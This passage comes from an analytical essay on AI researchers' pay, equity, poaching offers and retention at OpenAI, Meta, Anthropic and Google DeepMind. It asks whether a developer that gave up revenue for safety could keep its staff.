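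Jerry Tworek, a research executive at OpenAI, left in January 2026, three months after the October sale. He said he wanted to pursue research that was hard to do there. A payout might have made that choice easier, but his departure does not show that it did. OpenAI could learn more by using its own records to compare employees who had held equity for slightly more than two years at the time of a sale with those who had held it for slightly less. The two groups would be alike in most respects, but only the first could sell. If cash frees people to leave, more of the first group should have resigned in the following months.

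### When outside buyers lose interest

Outside investors buy employees' shares because they hope to sell them later for more. If a private developer announced that it would give up revenue, some investors would demand a lower price and others would not buy at all. The company could still publish its old valuation, but staff would not know what their shares were worth until somebody offered to buy them.

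Even a developer that is trying to grow can struggle to sell its shares. In September 2026 OpenAI sought $30 billion from investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because interest had fallen short, EconoTimes reports. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reports that it had raised about $11 billion by early December, and links the difficulty to the company's large operating losses. A valuation of $1.25 trillion would still be well above the $852 billion at which OpenAI bought shares from its staff in August. But a developer that had chosen to grow more slowly would have a weaker case to make to the same investors.

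If nobody were buying the company's shares, a researcher could not sell her vested shares whether she stayed or left, so that alone would not push her out. But she would value her unvested shares and any new grant less, and a rival whose shares she could sell would not need to offer her as many.

The developer could buy the shares itself, as OpenAI did, but giving up revenue would leave it with less cash to do so. A patron could supply the money instead. Buying $7 billion of shares a year would be a small expense for anyone able to secure a frontier developer's compute. Setting the price would be harder. If the patron paid what the shares were worth before the announcement, staff would lose nothing on the shares they sold, but they could take the money and resign. If it paid less, staff would bear part of the loss. The patron could also limit the sales to current employees, or spread them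 over several years, so that people had to stay to receive the full amount.

A listed developer does not have to find buyers, because somebody will nearly always buy its shares at some price. If it gave up revenue, its staff would see the effect in the share price, probably within minutes of the announcement. Anthropic's shares have already fallen by a third, from $111.50 to $73.85, in little more than a week. The market was weak, with American share indexes at seven-month lows on the day of the listing, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. By Oyer's reasoning, Anthropic would be more likely to lose researchers after a fall it caused itself than after a market-wide one, because its rivals' offers would not fall too.

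## Poaching offers: what Meta's 2025 hiring push bought

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to rebuild its AI research by hiring other developers' staff, for sums that few people in the field had seen before. It used poaching offers, which are unsolicited offers meant to draw a named person or team away from a rival. Meta had plenty of money and compute but no model among the best, so its campaign is a rough test of how far pay can make up for lagging behind other developers.

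### What a poaching offer is worth

Press reports usually give the total a recruit would receive if she stayed for the whole contract and every bonus and share grant paid out in full. The guaranteed part is smaller, often a salary, a signing bonus and any shares that vest at once. The final amount depends on how long she stays, whether she meets any targets and how the share price changes.

Suppose a researcher accepts $100 million over four years, made up of a $10 million signing bonus and $90 million in shares that vest evenly. She leaves after one year, when the share price has fallen by 20%. She keeps the bonus and shares now worth $18 million, so she gets $28 million before tax from the $100 million offer.

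Part of an offer may only replace what she loses by moving. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta's offers included large cash bonuses and compensation for equity that recruits forfeited at their old employers. If this researcher gave up $40 million in unvested OpenAI shares, her headline gain from moving was $60 million. But Meta's shares trade on an exchange, so she could sell them as they vested without waiting for a tender offer.

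### Why one researcher can be worth so much

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) how small differences in talent can lead to huge differences in pay. This happens when one person's work can serve a very large market at little extra cost, and when several mediocre performers are a poor substitute for an excellent one. A singer can sell the same recording to millions of people, most of whom would not accept three worse singers instead.

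AI research has both features. A better training method applies to all of a developer's compute, and ten adequate researchers may never find it. Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on training and research, and one researcher finds a way to get the same results with 1% less compute. That saves the developer $200 million a year. A colleague whose method saves 0.5% is worth $100 million a year less, although the two may be almost equally able. If the developer spent only $20 million a year, the difference would be $100,000.

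Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, made a similar calculation in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*. Meta's profit was $62.4 billion in 2024, and he reasoned that someone who raised it by 10% would be underpaid at $100 million. Ten percent is a lot to expect from one person, and Goldfarb also said that nobody yet knows whether these researchers are overpaid or underpaid.

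Employers also have to guess who will make the valuable discovery. In an interview, Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, compares research to digging for diamonds, where a few finds account for most of the value (虎嗅网, *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕*, 2026, in Chinese). If he is right, a developer may have to pay many people very well to get one valuable discovery. A famous recruit can also attract others. Amy Anton, a recruiter, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that this is like a football team signing a star quarterback, but warned that a "trophy case of researchers" is not enough without cohesion.

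This reasoning also applies to a developer that doesn't sell its models. If a patron paid for $20 billion of compute, the 1% saving would buy as much extra research as at a commercial company. But the developer would have no extra sales to cover the researcher's pay, so the patron would have to fund her salary too.

### Hiring a team by paying its company

Some of the people Meta wanted ran their own companies. A buyer can hire such people by paying their company for a minority stake or a licence to its technology, while the founders and chosen staff resign and join the buyer. The company's investors receive money, so they have less reason to object, and competition authorities usually scrutinise the deal less than they would a full takeover. Google brought back Noam Shazeer this way, through a licensing deal with his company, Character.AI.

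Meta used this kind of deal in June 2025, when it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. It received a 49% non-voting stake, and Wang left his post as Scale's chief executive to join Meta. He says the deal took five or six weeks from the first phone call. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) describes the investment as a way to poach Wang and the best people from Scale's safety and evaluation team. But Meta also received a stake in a working business, so it paid less than $14.3 billion for the people.

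Meta also wanted to hire Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, two investors who owned a venture fund with stakes in AI start-ups worth billions of dollars on paper. Huang and Weinberg reported in *Meta in Talks to Hire AI Investors Friedman and Gross* that Meta was negotiating to buy out part of the fund while it recruited them. Kan and colleagues put the cost at more than $1 billion. Gross left his job as chief executive of Safe Superintelligence to join Meta.

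### From Llama 4 to the new laboratory

Meta had been a strong developer of open models, which anyone can download. Two of its Llama 3 models were the best open models when they came out, according to Kan and colleagues. Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025, and Meta later stopped preparing the largest version, Behemoth, for public release. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 came out, eventually said the team had "fudged" some of its published results.

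Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by creating Meta Superintelligence Labs under Wang. He reportedly kept a list of the researchers he wanted and contacted many of them himself. According to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

By the end of June, Meta had hired at least 14 researchers, most of them from OpenAI. Four of them signed on a single Friday, according to Fortune's *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (2025). One of the four, Shengjia Zhao, had helped create ChatGPT, and Meta named him the laboratory's chief scientist in July (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*). Meta also hired researchers from Google, Anthropic and Apple.

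### The $100 million offers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta was making "giant offers to a lot of people on our team". Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*, sets his claim beside the later press reports. The three largest public claims, and Meta's answers to them, were these:

| Claim | Headline sum | Meta's answer |
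|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | signing bonuses of $100 million, and more than that in yearly pay | "just a lie" |
| Wired, July 2025 | up to $300 million over four years, with over $100 million in the first | false and "misrepresented" |
| The Wall Street Journal, 2025 | up to $1.5 billion over six years, for one researcher | "inaccurate and ridiculous" |

The denials dispute that Meta paid signing bonuses of $100 million, but they don't rule out total pay of that size. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, made the first denial at a staff meeting. Siegler, in *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer*, also quotes him telling employees that Meta was paying a premium for a small number of leadership roles, and that the $100 million was made up of "all these different things" and was not a signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved together from OpenAI's Zurich office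 to Meta, also wrote publicly that they had not received signing bonuses of $100 million.

Wired's account is compatible with both statements. It reported that Meta had made at least ten of its largest offers to OpenAI staff, mainly for leadership roles (The Decoder, 2025). These packages included shares that vested immediately in the first year, which a recruit might see as close to a signing bonus. But nobody who had left OpenAI for Meta by then had received the $300 million offer. Altman was probably right that some offers exceeded $100 million, but wrong if he meant that Meta was offering many people that much cash to sign.

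OpenAI had reason to exaggerate Meta's offers, because it looked better if the people who left had gone for the money, while Meta had to calm thousands of employees who had received no such offer and so had reason to understate them. Lutz puts the median pay of a research scientist at Meta at around $400,000 a year. An offer of $300 million over four years is $75 million a year, nearly 190 times as much. Zuckerberg said many of the reported numbers were inaccurate but agreed that the best people command "an absolute premium".

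### Who accepted and who refused

The OpenAI researchers who received the largest offers seem to have turned them down. One refused the post of chief scientist. Several employees told Wired they had weighed the money against the influence they would have at each company, and expected to have more influence at OpenAI. Another said it would take about $100 million to get them to work at Meta. Altman told his staff that Meta had failed to get OpenAI's top people and had to go "quite far down their list". He praised the industry as mission-oriented, though he said there would "always be some mercenaries".

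Researchers' existing shares make it harder to tell whether these refusals show that they care about more than pay. OpenAI's valuation more than tripled between its share sales of December 2024 and October 2025. Meta was already worth nearly $2 trillion and could hardly have grown that fast, so a researcher with a large OpenAI holding might have expected to do well by staying. But staying meant turning down shares she could sell at once and keeping shares she could sell only when OpenAI allowed it. Anyone who made that choice was very optimistic about OpenAI, wanted something that Meta could not offer, or both.

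People also refused much smaller sums. *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* describes a person who didn't pursue a job at Meta because an extra few hundred thousand dollars was not worth a worse working life.

A refusal wasn't always final. Zuckerberg reportedly offered about $1 billion for Thinking Machines Lab, but its chief executive, Mira Murati, refused. Meta then approached her staff individually. Wired reported in July 2025 that more than a dozen of them had heard from Meta and that none had accepted. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder and the subject of the $1.5 billion report, was among those who said no, but he joined Meta that October.

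By April 2026 Meta had hired five of the start-up's founding members, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). Meta may have improved its offers, or the five may have lost confidence in the start-up, which was also losing founders to OpenAI. Nobody has published the terms they accepted, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to money.

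### How rivals answered

OpenAI appealed to its staff's sense of mission, but it also paid them more. Mark Chen, one of its research leaders, compared Meta's poaching to a home break-in, and Bosworth said OpenAI was making counteroffers. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that OpenAI began to improve its pay after losing valued employees. In August 2025, OpenAI also gave many researchers and engineers special bonuses, some reportedly worth millions of dollars. Meta's offers therefore cost OpenAI money even when people refused them. Because OpenAI also raised pay, we can't tell whether mission alone would have kept its staff.

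Amodei said on the *Big Technology* podcast in July 2025 that he had told Anthropic's staff the company would not match Meta's offers to individuals. Anthropic assigns each employee a level and pays everyone at that level the same. He argued that it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg happened to choose that person. He also thought that breaking this rule would damage the company's culture more than losing a few people would.

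Meta did hire a few people from Anthropic, but Amodei's policy of not paying similar researchers very different amounts seems to have held. Such a policy is much easier to accept at a company where all the researchers are doing well. Anthropic's rising share price was making its staff rich without a patron having to pay for it, and by August 2026 its salaries were the highest in the industry, according to The Next Web's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*. If a developer with falling shares adopted the same policy, more of its staff might take outside offers.

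The Next Web reports that Google DeepMind instead enforced non-compete clauses of six to twelve months, on full salary, so that people who resigned could not immediately work for a rival.

### Who left Meta, and how soon

Some recruits left within weeks. *Zuckerberg's AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* (Murphy, Criddle and Hammond, 2025) reports that, within days of joining Meta, Zhao threatened to return to OpenAI and even signed the employment papers to do so. Meta gave him the title of chief scientist shortly afterwards. The company said he had been the scientific lead from the start and it had only waited to formalise the title.

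Ethan Knight left a few weeks after joining, and Avi Verma, formerly of OpenAI, completed Meta's paperwork but never showed up for his first day. Rishabh Agarwal, who had joined in April, announced in August that he was leaving "to take on a different kind of risk". One former insider said some recruits were frustrated by bureaucracy and by having to compete for compute that Meta had promised them. Meta replied that some attrition was normal and that most of those leaving were long-serving employees.

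The new hierarchy also drove out existing staff. LeCun left in November 2025, after twelve years, when Meta asked him to report to Wang. "You don't tell a researcher what to do," he later told the Financial Times. He raised $1 billion for a new company and recruited its founding team almost entirely from Meta's AI research staff. Meta had also cut about 600 jobs in research and AI infrastructure that October, so its new hires have to be weighed against the people it lost or dismissed.

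Tulloch stayed at Meta for about eleven months, and his reasons for leaving are not public. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, first reported the departure on 9 September 2026 and wrote that Tulloch had delayed it until Meta launched Muse, its AI assistant. The Wall Street Journal reported that he was joining Anthropic, although neither company had confirmed it at the time.

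The sum he finally accepted is not known either. The $1.5 billion figure was based on every bonus and share grant paying out in full over six years. Even if he had agreed to those terms and earned the money evenly, he would have received about $230 million in eleven months, 15% of the total, and forfeited the rest. If he did go to Anthropic, he chose a developer that had both better models and fast-rising shares, so we can't tell from his move which mattered more to him.

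Hiring a whole team could fail just as quickly. In late June 2026 Meta recruited Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the co-founders of the AI safety start-up Virtue AI, and some of their staff. About three months later it dismissed them. A spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". According to a Korean report, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026), the spokesman blamed a clash of working styles.

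These cases don't show what share of Meta's recruits stayed, because Meta has not published a retention rate and reporters are more likely to write about a famous researcher who leaves than about one who stays. Wang and Friedman were both still there in October 2026. Meta could also still attract well-known people, including Luke Metz, who joined in August, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Metz had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines and returned to OpenAI only that January. A developer that hires someone who changes employers that often can't count on keeping him.

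### What the money bought

The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about ten months after starting work. The model trailed on most benchmarks behind DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese open models from around the same time. Kan and colleagues tested its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, in July and judged it roughly equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for general agent work. Anthropic had released stronger models by then, and Kan and colleagues moved none of their own work to Meta's models. They argued that the rate of improvement mattered more than the starting point, because rebuilding a team causes a temporary setback.

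Meta did improve quickly. Wang says fewer than 200 people built the Muse assistant, which went from first prototype to public launch in about seven months and has millions of users. A month after the launch, and after Tulloch had left, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced a model that the company described as state of the art for personal and professional agents.

Muse Wonder was still well short of the best model overall. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), the independent testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 44 points on its Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Muse Wonder's score does not cover Muse Wonder Full, a second model in the series, which may do better.

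Meta's money brought in experienced people within weeks and produced a competitive model within about a year and a half. But Meta did not take the lead, and some of the people it wanted most did not stay. Hiring can't fully explain the progress or the remaining gap, because Meta changed much else at the same time. It planned to spend between $115 billion and $135 billion on capital projects in 2026, mainly for AI. In May it also assigned about 3,000 engineers to write training tasks for its models, and it had begun to record how employees use their computers so that the models could learn from their work. The old Llama team might have done nearly as well with the same resources. Llama 4 had failed despite Meta's wealth, which suggests that the people or the way Meta organised them mattered, but one bad release isn't enough to judge how much.

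Even these pay offers were small compared with Meta's spending on compute. If all ten of the OpenAI staff had accepted $300 million over four years, Meta would have owed them $750 million a year, or about 0.6% of its planned capital spending for 2026. A patron who could supply a frontier developer with compute could therefore also afford to pay dozens of its researchers this much. The patron would also start from a better position than Meta, which had to persuade people to leave developers with better models. A developer already at the frontier would only have to persuade its own researchers to stay, though this advantage would last only as long as they thought its models were among the best.

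## Working at the frontier: what researchers want besides pay

Meta had to pay so much partly because its models were behind, which suggests that researchers value working where the best models are. According to Axios, leading researchers want plenty of compute, a say in what their employer builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Frontier developers also offer able colleagues, access to unreleased models and a prestigious name, and only some of what attracts researchers to them depends on sales.

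### What the frontier offers a researcher

A researcher with an idea for training models needs compute to test it, so she cares about how much her employer lets her use, which may be far less than it owns. Google planned to spend $205 billion in 2026, according to The Week's *Google* (2026), yet its researchers had to compete for chips. 智东西's *谷歌大调整内幕* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, describes friction between Google DeepMind and Google's cloud business over a limited supply of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. The cloud business rents chips to customers, which leaves fewer for DeepMind's experiments.

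Selling less could therefore give researchers more compute, as long as someone other than customers had paid for it. Suppose a developer has a million chips, uses 600,000 to serve customers and divides the rest among 1,000 researchers, who get 400 each. If it halved its sales, and serving customers then took half as many chips, each researcher would get 700.

Researchers' wish to use the strongest internal models is harder to document. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left in summer 2026 and was reportedly rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. A strong starting model makes that work easier, but Weng cited her health and a wish for a more focused job. In any case, a developer with secure compute could train strong models for its own staff without selling them.

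Researchers also follow people they admire. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind shakeup*, reports that Oriol Vinyals came to Google in 2013 after a quick exchange of emails with Jeff Dean, later its chief scientist. The two left together in August 2026 to found a start-up, and Vinyals wrote that Dean was "challenging me to take the next leap". A lab can have good colleagues without revenue, but when researchers stay for their colleagues, some departures can lead to more. If ten researchers left because their shares had fallen, others who had stayed mainly to work with them might follow, whatever they thought about pay.

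Researchers who want influence over what gets built may leave a developer that holds products back. 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, first left Google in 2021 because it would not release a chatbot he had built with a colleague. A developer that gave up revenue could lose people the same way, even if a patron replaced all the pay they would lose, because some researchers want the public to use their work. One recruiter told Axios that researchers change jobs partly for money and partly out of "some ego about changing the world". Releasing a model for free might satisfy some of them.

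Commercial focus does the most damage to researchers' freedom to choose and publish their work. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former engineer who said that people who joined DeepMind before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had also introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo for some papers on generative AI to keep competitors from benefiting. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. A developer with no products to protect would have less need for such rules, although it might still withhold results that could help someone build a dangerous model.

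Prestige depends more on having users than on revenue. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks employment in technology, suggests that Claude's popularity with programmers may help Anthropic recruit, because engineers often favour companies whose products they admire and use. Outside programmers could not have formed that opinion if Anthropic had kept its models to itself. But a developer can have many users and earn little from them, as Meta did when it let anyone download its Llama models.

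### Counting who moves where

Zeki Data, a British company, has tried to measure these moves. Its analysis, which Nolan reports, tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies, using public information from August 2026. It leaves out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. SignalFire's earlier figures cover 2023 and 2024 and come from LinkedIn profiles.

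| Developer | Arrivals for each departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not given | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |

DeepMind's ratio was about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023. Its rivals' figures are a year older, so the comparison is uneven.

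Fast growth inflates these ratios. Suppose a developer starts the year with N researchers, a share d of them leave, and the total still grows by a share g. The developer must have hired (g + d)N people and lost dN, so its ratio of arrivals to departures is

(g + d) / d = 1 + g/d.

If every developer lost 10% of its researchers each year, the growth rates in the table would give Anthropic a ratio of about 16, OpenAI nearly 11 and DeepMind less than 4. Much of Anthropic's lead could come from hiring quickly rather than from keeping people happy. Many of its staff are also new because it has grown fast, and people seldom resign in their first few months, especially if they must wait a year for their first shares.

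The same formula gives two different explanations for the fall in DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures from 12 to 2. If 10% of its researchers left every year, growth must have slowed from 110% a year to 10%. If it instead grew steadily by 27% a year, the share leaving must have risen from about 2.5% a year to 27%. Only the second explanation involves an exodus, and the ratios alone can't show which is closer to the truth. Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind in April 2023, and if Zeki counted those transfers as arrivals, the starting ratio is too high.

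DeepMind probably has more specialists in language models and multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text, than it had a year earlier, although Zeki reported that it was losing expertise in both. These specialists made up 19.2% of the past year's leavers and only 15.6% of recruits, but DeepMind hired two people for each one who left. For every 100 departures, it would therefore lose about 19 specialists and gain about 31, though the newcomers may be less experienced.

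Growth doesn't distort a retention rate, because the rate is calculated for a fixed group of recruits. In SignalFire's data, DeepMind's retention rate was almost as high as Anthropic's, and OpenAI's was much lower. But these rates cover all employees, and Meta's covers the whole company because LinkedIn doesn't list its AI group separately. Anthropic was also so young that few people could have completed two years there. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) makes the same point about Anthropic and OpenAI.

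SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. Part of the difference arises because larger companies have more people to lose. OpenAI had a little more than twice Anthropic's staff at the end of 2024. If the same share of each company's staff had moved to the other, the ratio would have been about two to one in Anthropic's favor, far below eight to one.

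People update their public profiles late or not at all, so some departures show up late and others never do. A DeepMind researcher serving out a non-compete clause, for example, may still appear to be employed there. Because Zeki excludes executives, its counts may also leave out some of the best-known people who left. Profiles also can't show how much a team relied on someone or why that person resigned.

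### Google DeepMind's losses in 2026

Google DeepMind has plenty of cash and compute, so its loss of researchers in 2026 helps show what else they want. Its Gemini model briefly led the field in November 2025, but Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook it, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026). In April, Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged hundreds of employees to move faster. By August, Google had delayed its next flagship model by two months because it still lagged in areas such as coding.

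Shazeer, whom Google had brought back in 2024 to help lead Gemini, announced on 18 June that he was joining OpenAI. The next day John Jumper said he was leaving for Anthropic. He had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold with him and then on Gemini, soon followed him to Anthropic. On 5 August Dean and Vinyals left with two colleagues, which meant Gemini had lost three of its technical leaders in seven weeks. Demis Hassabis handed over the daily running of DeepMind the same day.

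Five current and former employees told Nolan that the reasons for the departures included cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, shares in companies about to go public, frustration with Google's place in the race, and low morale. 凤凰网, relaying Business Insider, considers the shares the simplest explanation, but acknowledges that OpenAI and Anthropic also attract people by focusing almost entirely on frontier AI.

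The timing supports the explanation based on shares. Anthropic had announced its draft filing on 1 June, and OpenAI had filed confidentially by the time Shazeer joined it. But money should matter least to the most famous of these people. Shazeer was already rich from Character.AI, and Dean had joined Google five years before it went public. The prospect of a listing better explains the choices of less senior researchers, who had more to gain from one large grant. Axios reports that some also worry AI will soon automate much of their work, which would make it urgent to earn while their skills are scarce.

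Product focus seems to have hurt the AlphaFold team. By Zeki's count, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the authors over the previous year, some of them to Gemini. But Jumper, Adler and Pritzel chose Anthropic, which earns its income from a single family of models and presumably has at least as much reason as DeepMind to focus on products. They may have expected more say over their work there, or wanted to stay together.

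Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that DeepMind's hiring and retention worsened as it tightened its publication rules. But publication limits alone can't explain where people went. A quarter of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined Anthropic, which generally doesn't publish its capabilities research either. Researchers who wanted to publish freely would have had more reason to go to a university or a start-up with an open publication policy.

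Frustration at falling behind fits the summer's departures better, because they came after Gemini had lost its lead. It can't explain the whole decline in Zeki's ratio, which peaked in 2023. Google had also moved some of its AI leadership from London to California. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that some London staff were leaving, and a few may not have wanted to live in California.

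Researchers can also lose freedom when their laboratory falls behind. Under Hassabis, DeepMind ran more research projects than its rivals, and he opposed some steps that might have brought Google's parent company new revenue, according to Reuters reporting summarised by 凤凰网. His supporters deny that he neglected the parent company's commercial interests. Google had been reducing DeepMind's independence since buying the laboratory in 2014, and the reorganisation reduced it further while Gemini was behind. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that the changes would serve both frontier models and science. The patron of a developer that gave up revenue might similarly leave the researchers alone while the models were strong and interfere once they weren't.

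Dean's departure is harder to explain by a company's position at the frontier or an upcoming stock listing. He founded Discovery Loop with Vinyals, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le, and it had no staff or office when they announced it. They want AI to propose experiments, run them, judge the results and try again, starting with experiments on the company's own machine-learning algorithms. GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend* reports that Google invested and will supply computing power for at least the first year.

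When asked at Stanford what he could do outside Google but not inside, Dean first mentioned focus, because everyone in a small company can work towards one goal. He also said that a small team with enough money can now rent a great deal of compute. Google's chief executive had reportedly met the founders several times to persuade them to stay (刘, 2026, *只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*). *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that Dean also thought large companies were better suited to building infrastructure and paying for long-term research.

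The New York Times, quoted in The Week, instead emphasised venture funding and the chance to run a company. The two accounts are compatible, because investors' money gave Dean both valuable shares and control over his work. A developer that gave up revenue could offer a researcher like him control and compute, but would struggle to offer valuable shares unless investors believed his work would eventually make money.

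### Apple's losses and OpenAI's

Apple is much richer than OpenAI but has no model near the frontier, and Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. This is only weak evidence that money can't keep people at a company that is behind. The count covers former employees of every kind, and few of Apple's more than 150,000 staff do AI research. Even the researchers who moved may have done so for pay, because OpenAI could offer shares with much more room to grow.

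OpenAI had fast-growing products and some of the best models, but still lost senior researchers who thought products were crowding out other work. Jan Leike, who left for Anthropic in 2024, accused it of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Jerry Tworek also left, to do research he found hard to do at OpenAI. Two people can't show how common the complaint was, but both were senior enough for their departures to matter.

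OpenAI also had to pay heavily to stop people from joining Safe Superintelligence, the start-up that its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had founded without a product to sell. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) cites a Reuters report of retention bonuses above $2 million and additional equity of $20 million or more. A compensating differential is the pay that a worker will give up for a better feature of a job. OpenAI's counteroffers reflect more than the differential for working with Sutskever on research alone, because they also had to compete with his start-up's shares, which were potentially worth a great deal.

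### Telling pay and frontier standing apart

A lab's pay and its standing at the frontier are hard to separate because each helps produce the other. A better model raises expected sales and so the value of the lab's shares, and valuable shares help attract people who can build the next model. A researcher who joined Anthropic in June 2026 got to work with excellent models and received shares in a company about to go public, and she may not have known which was the reason she joined. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Amodei has worried about recruits coming for the money rather than the mission.

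The destinations of DeepMind's leavers provide a little evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI, which offered both attractions, took 39% of them. Meta took 21%, although its models were weaker than Google's for most of that year and its shares were already listed. Those who joined Meta evidently did not think they had to work at the frontier. Meta's pay is the obvious reason they went, though some may have wanted a bigger role. The remaining 40% went elsewhere, including to start-ups. David Silver, a DeepMind veteran, raised $1.1 billion for a new company that investors valued at $5.1 billion, so founders who leave the frontier can still have a chance of great wealth.

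SignalFire's retention rates are evidence that pay is not researchers' main motive. OpenAI's valuation rose almost sixfold between early 2023 and late 2024, which gave its staff a strong financial reason to stay. Yet about a third of OpenAI's recruits left within two years, compared with 22% at DeepMind, where equity pay came as shares in a listed company. The difference reflects more than researchers' preferences, because OpenAI went through a leadership crisis in that period and non-compete clauses may have discouraged some people from leaving DeepMind.

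Premise 2 is therefore partly right. Researchers respond to both pay and a developer's standing at the frontier, but many also move for colleagues, control over their work or freedom from product work, and nobody has measured how much each matters. A developer with secure compute could keep offering most of these things after giving up revenue. It would immediately lose part of its pay advantage, and it would lose some prestige if fewer people used its models.

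The dates of resignations could provide better evidence. If researchers cared most about working at the leading lab, DeepMind should have lost fewer of them while Gemini led in late 2025 and more once it fell behind. If they cared most about equity, departures should have risen with Anthropic's valuation in February and May 2026. Notice periods and non-compete clauses would make either pattern harder to see. Comparing departures before and after Anthropic's listing would be cleaner, because new recruits now receive shares at a market price and have no listing to look forward to. If DeepMind's researchers keep leaving for Anthropic at the same rate in 2027, the prospect of a listing probably didn't draw most of those who left before it.

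## Mission and safety as reasons to join, stay or leave

Some researchers would accept lower pay from a developer that gave up revenue for safety, because they would think its work mattered more. If there were enough of them, premise 4 would be false. Many AI researchers have said publicly that they fear what their industry is building, but far fewer have given up money over it. Those who have are better evidence of how much a developer could save on pay than those who have only spoken.

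### What people give up for work they value

Suppose a researcher would accept $600,000 a year from a developer whose aims she shares but would want $800,000 to work for one she distrusts. Her compensating differential, the pay she would give up to work for the first developer, is $200,000, or 25% of the higher salary.

Comparing what people earn can hide how much pay they give up to publish their research, because more able people tend to get better offers everywhere. Suppose a company that forbids publishing offers one biologist $80,000 and a less able one $60,000, while a company that allows it offers them $60,000 and $45,000. Each would earn 25% less at the company that allows publishing. But if the abler biologist chooses to publish and the other takes the higher pay, both earn $60,000, and comparing their salaries shows no difference.

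Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing offers to the same person. He surveyed biologists with doctorates who were about to take a job, 66 of whom had more than one offer, for a total of 166 offers. Employers that allowed publication offered about 25% less than others offered the same biologist, or roughly $15,000 on a typical salary of $60,000. The difference disappeared when Stern ignored who had received each offer. Employers that rewarded publication also offered less.

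The true value scientists put on publishing could be higher than 25%. Williams (2015) explains in *Scientific workforce* that an employer may also gain from taking part in open science, because its research becomes more productive, and may share that gain with its staff. Stern measured the discount that remained after any such sharing.

But his estimate is fragile. Fewer than one offer in ten forbade publication, so it rests on about a dozen offers at most. When he left out university jobs, the discount shrank and was only marginally significant. He also recorded whether an offer included stock options but not what they were worth, which would be a serious omission in a study of AI researchers.

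Safety work is supposed to benefit everyone, unlike publishing, which benefits the scientist herself. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) tested the appeal of a social purpose in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*. They set up a real company, advertised jobs, and varied both the pay and whether they presented the work as socially useful. Presenting it as socially useful attracted 25% more applicants, about as many as a 36% pay rise would have, and those it attracted were more productive. These were short-term jobs at modest wages, so nobody had to give up valuable shares to take one. Purpose and pay also reinforced each other in the experiment, whereas a developer that gave up revenue would be trying to replace pay with purpose.

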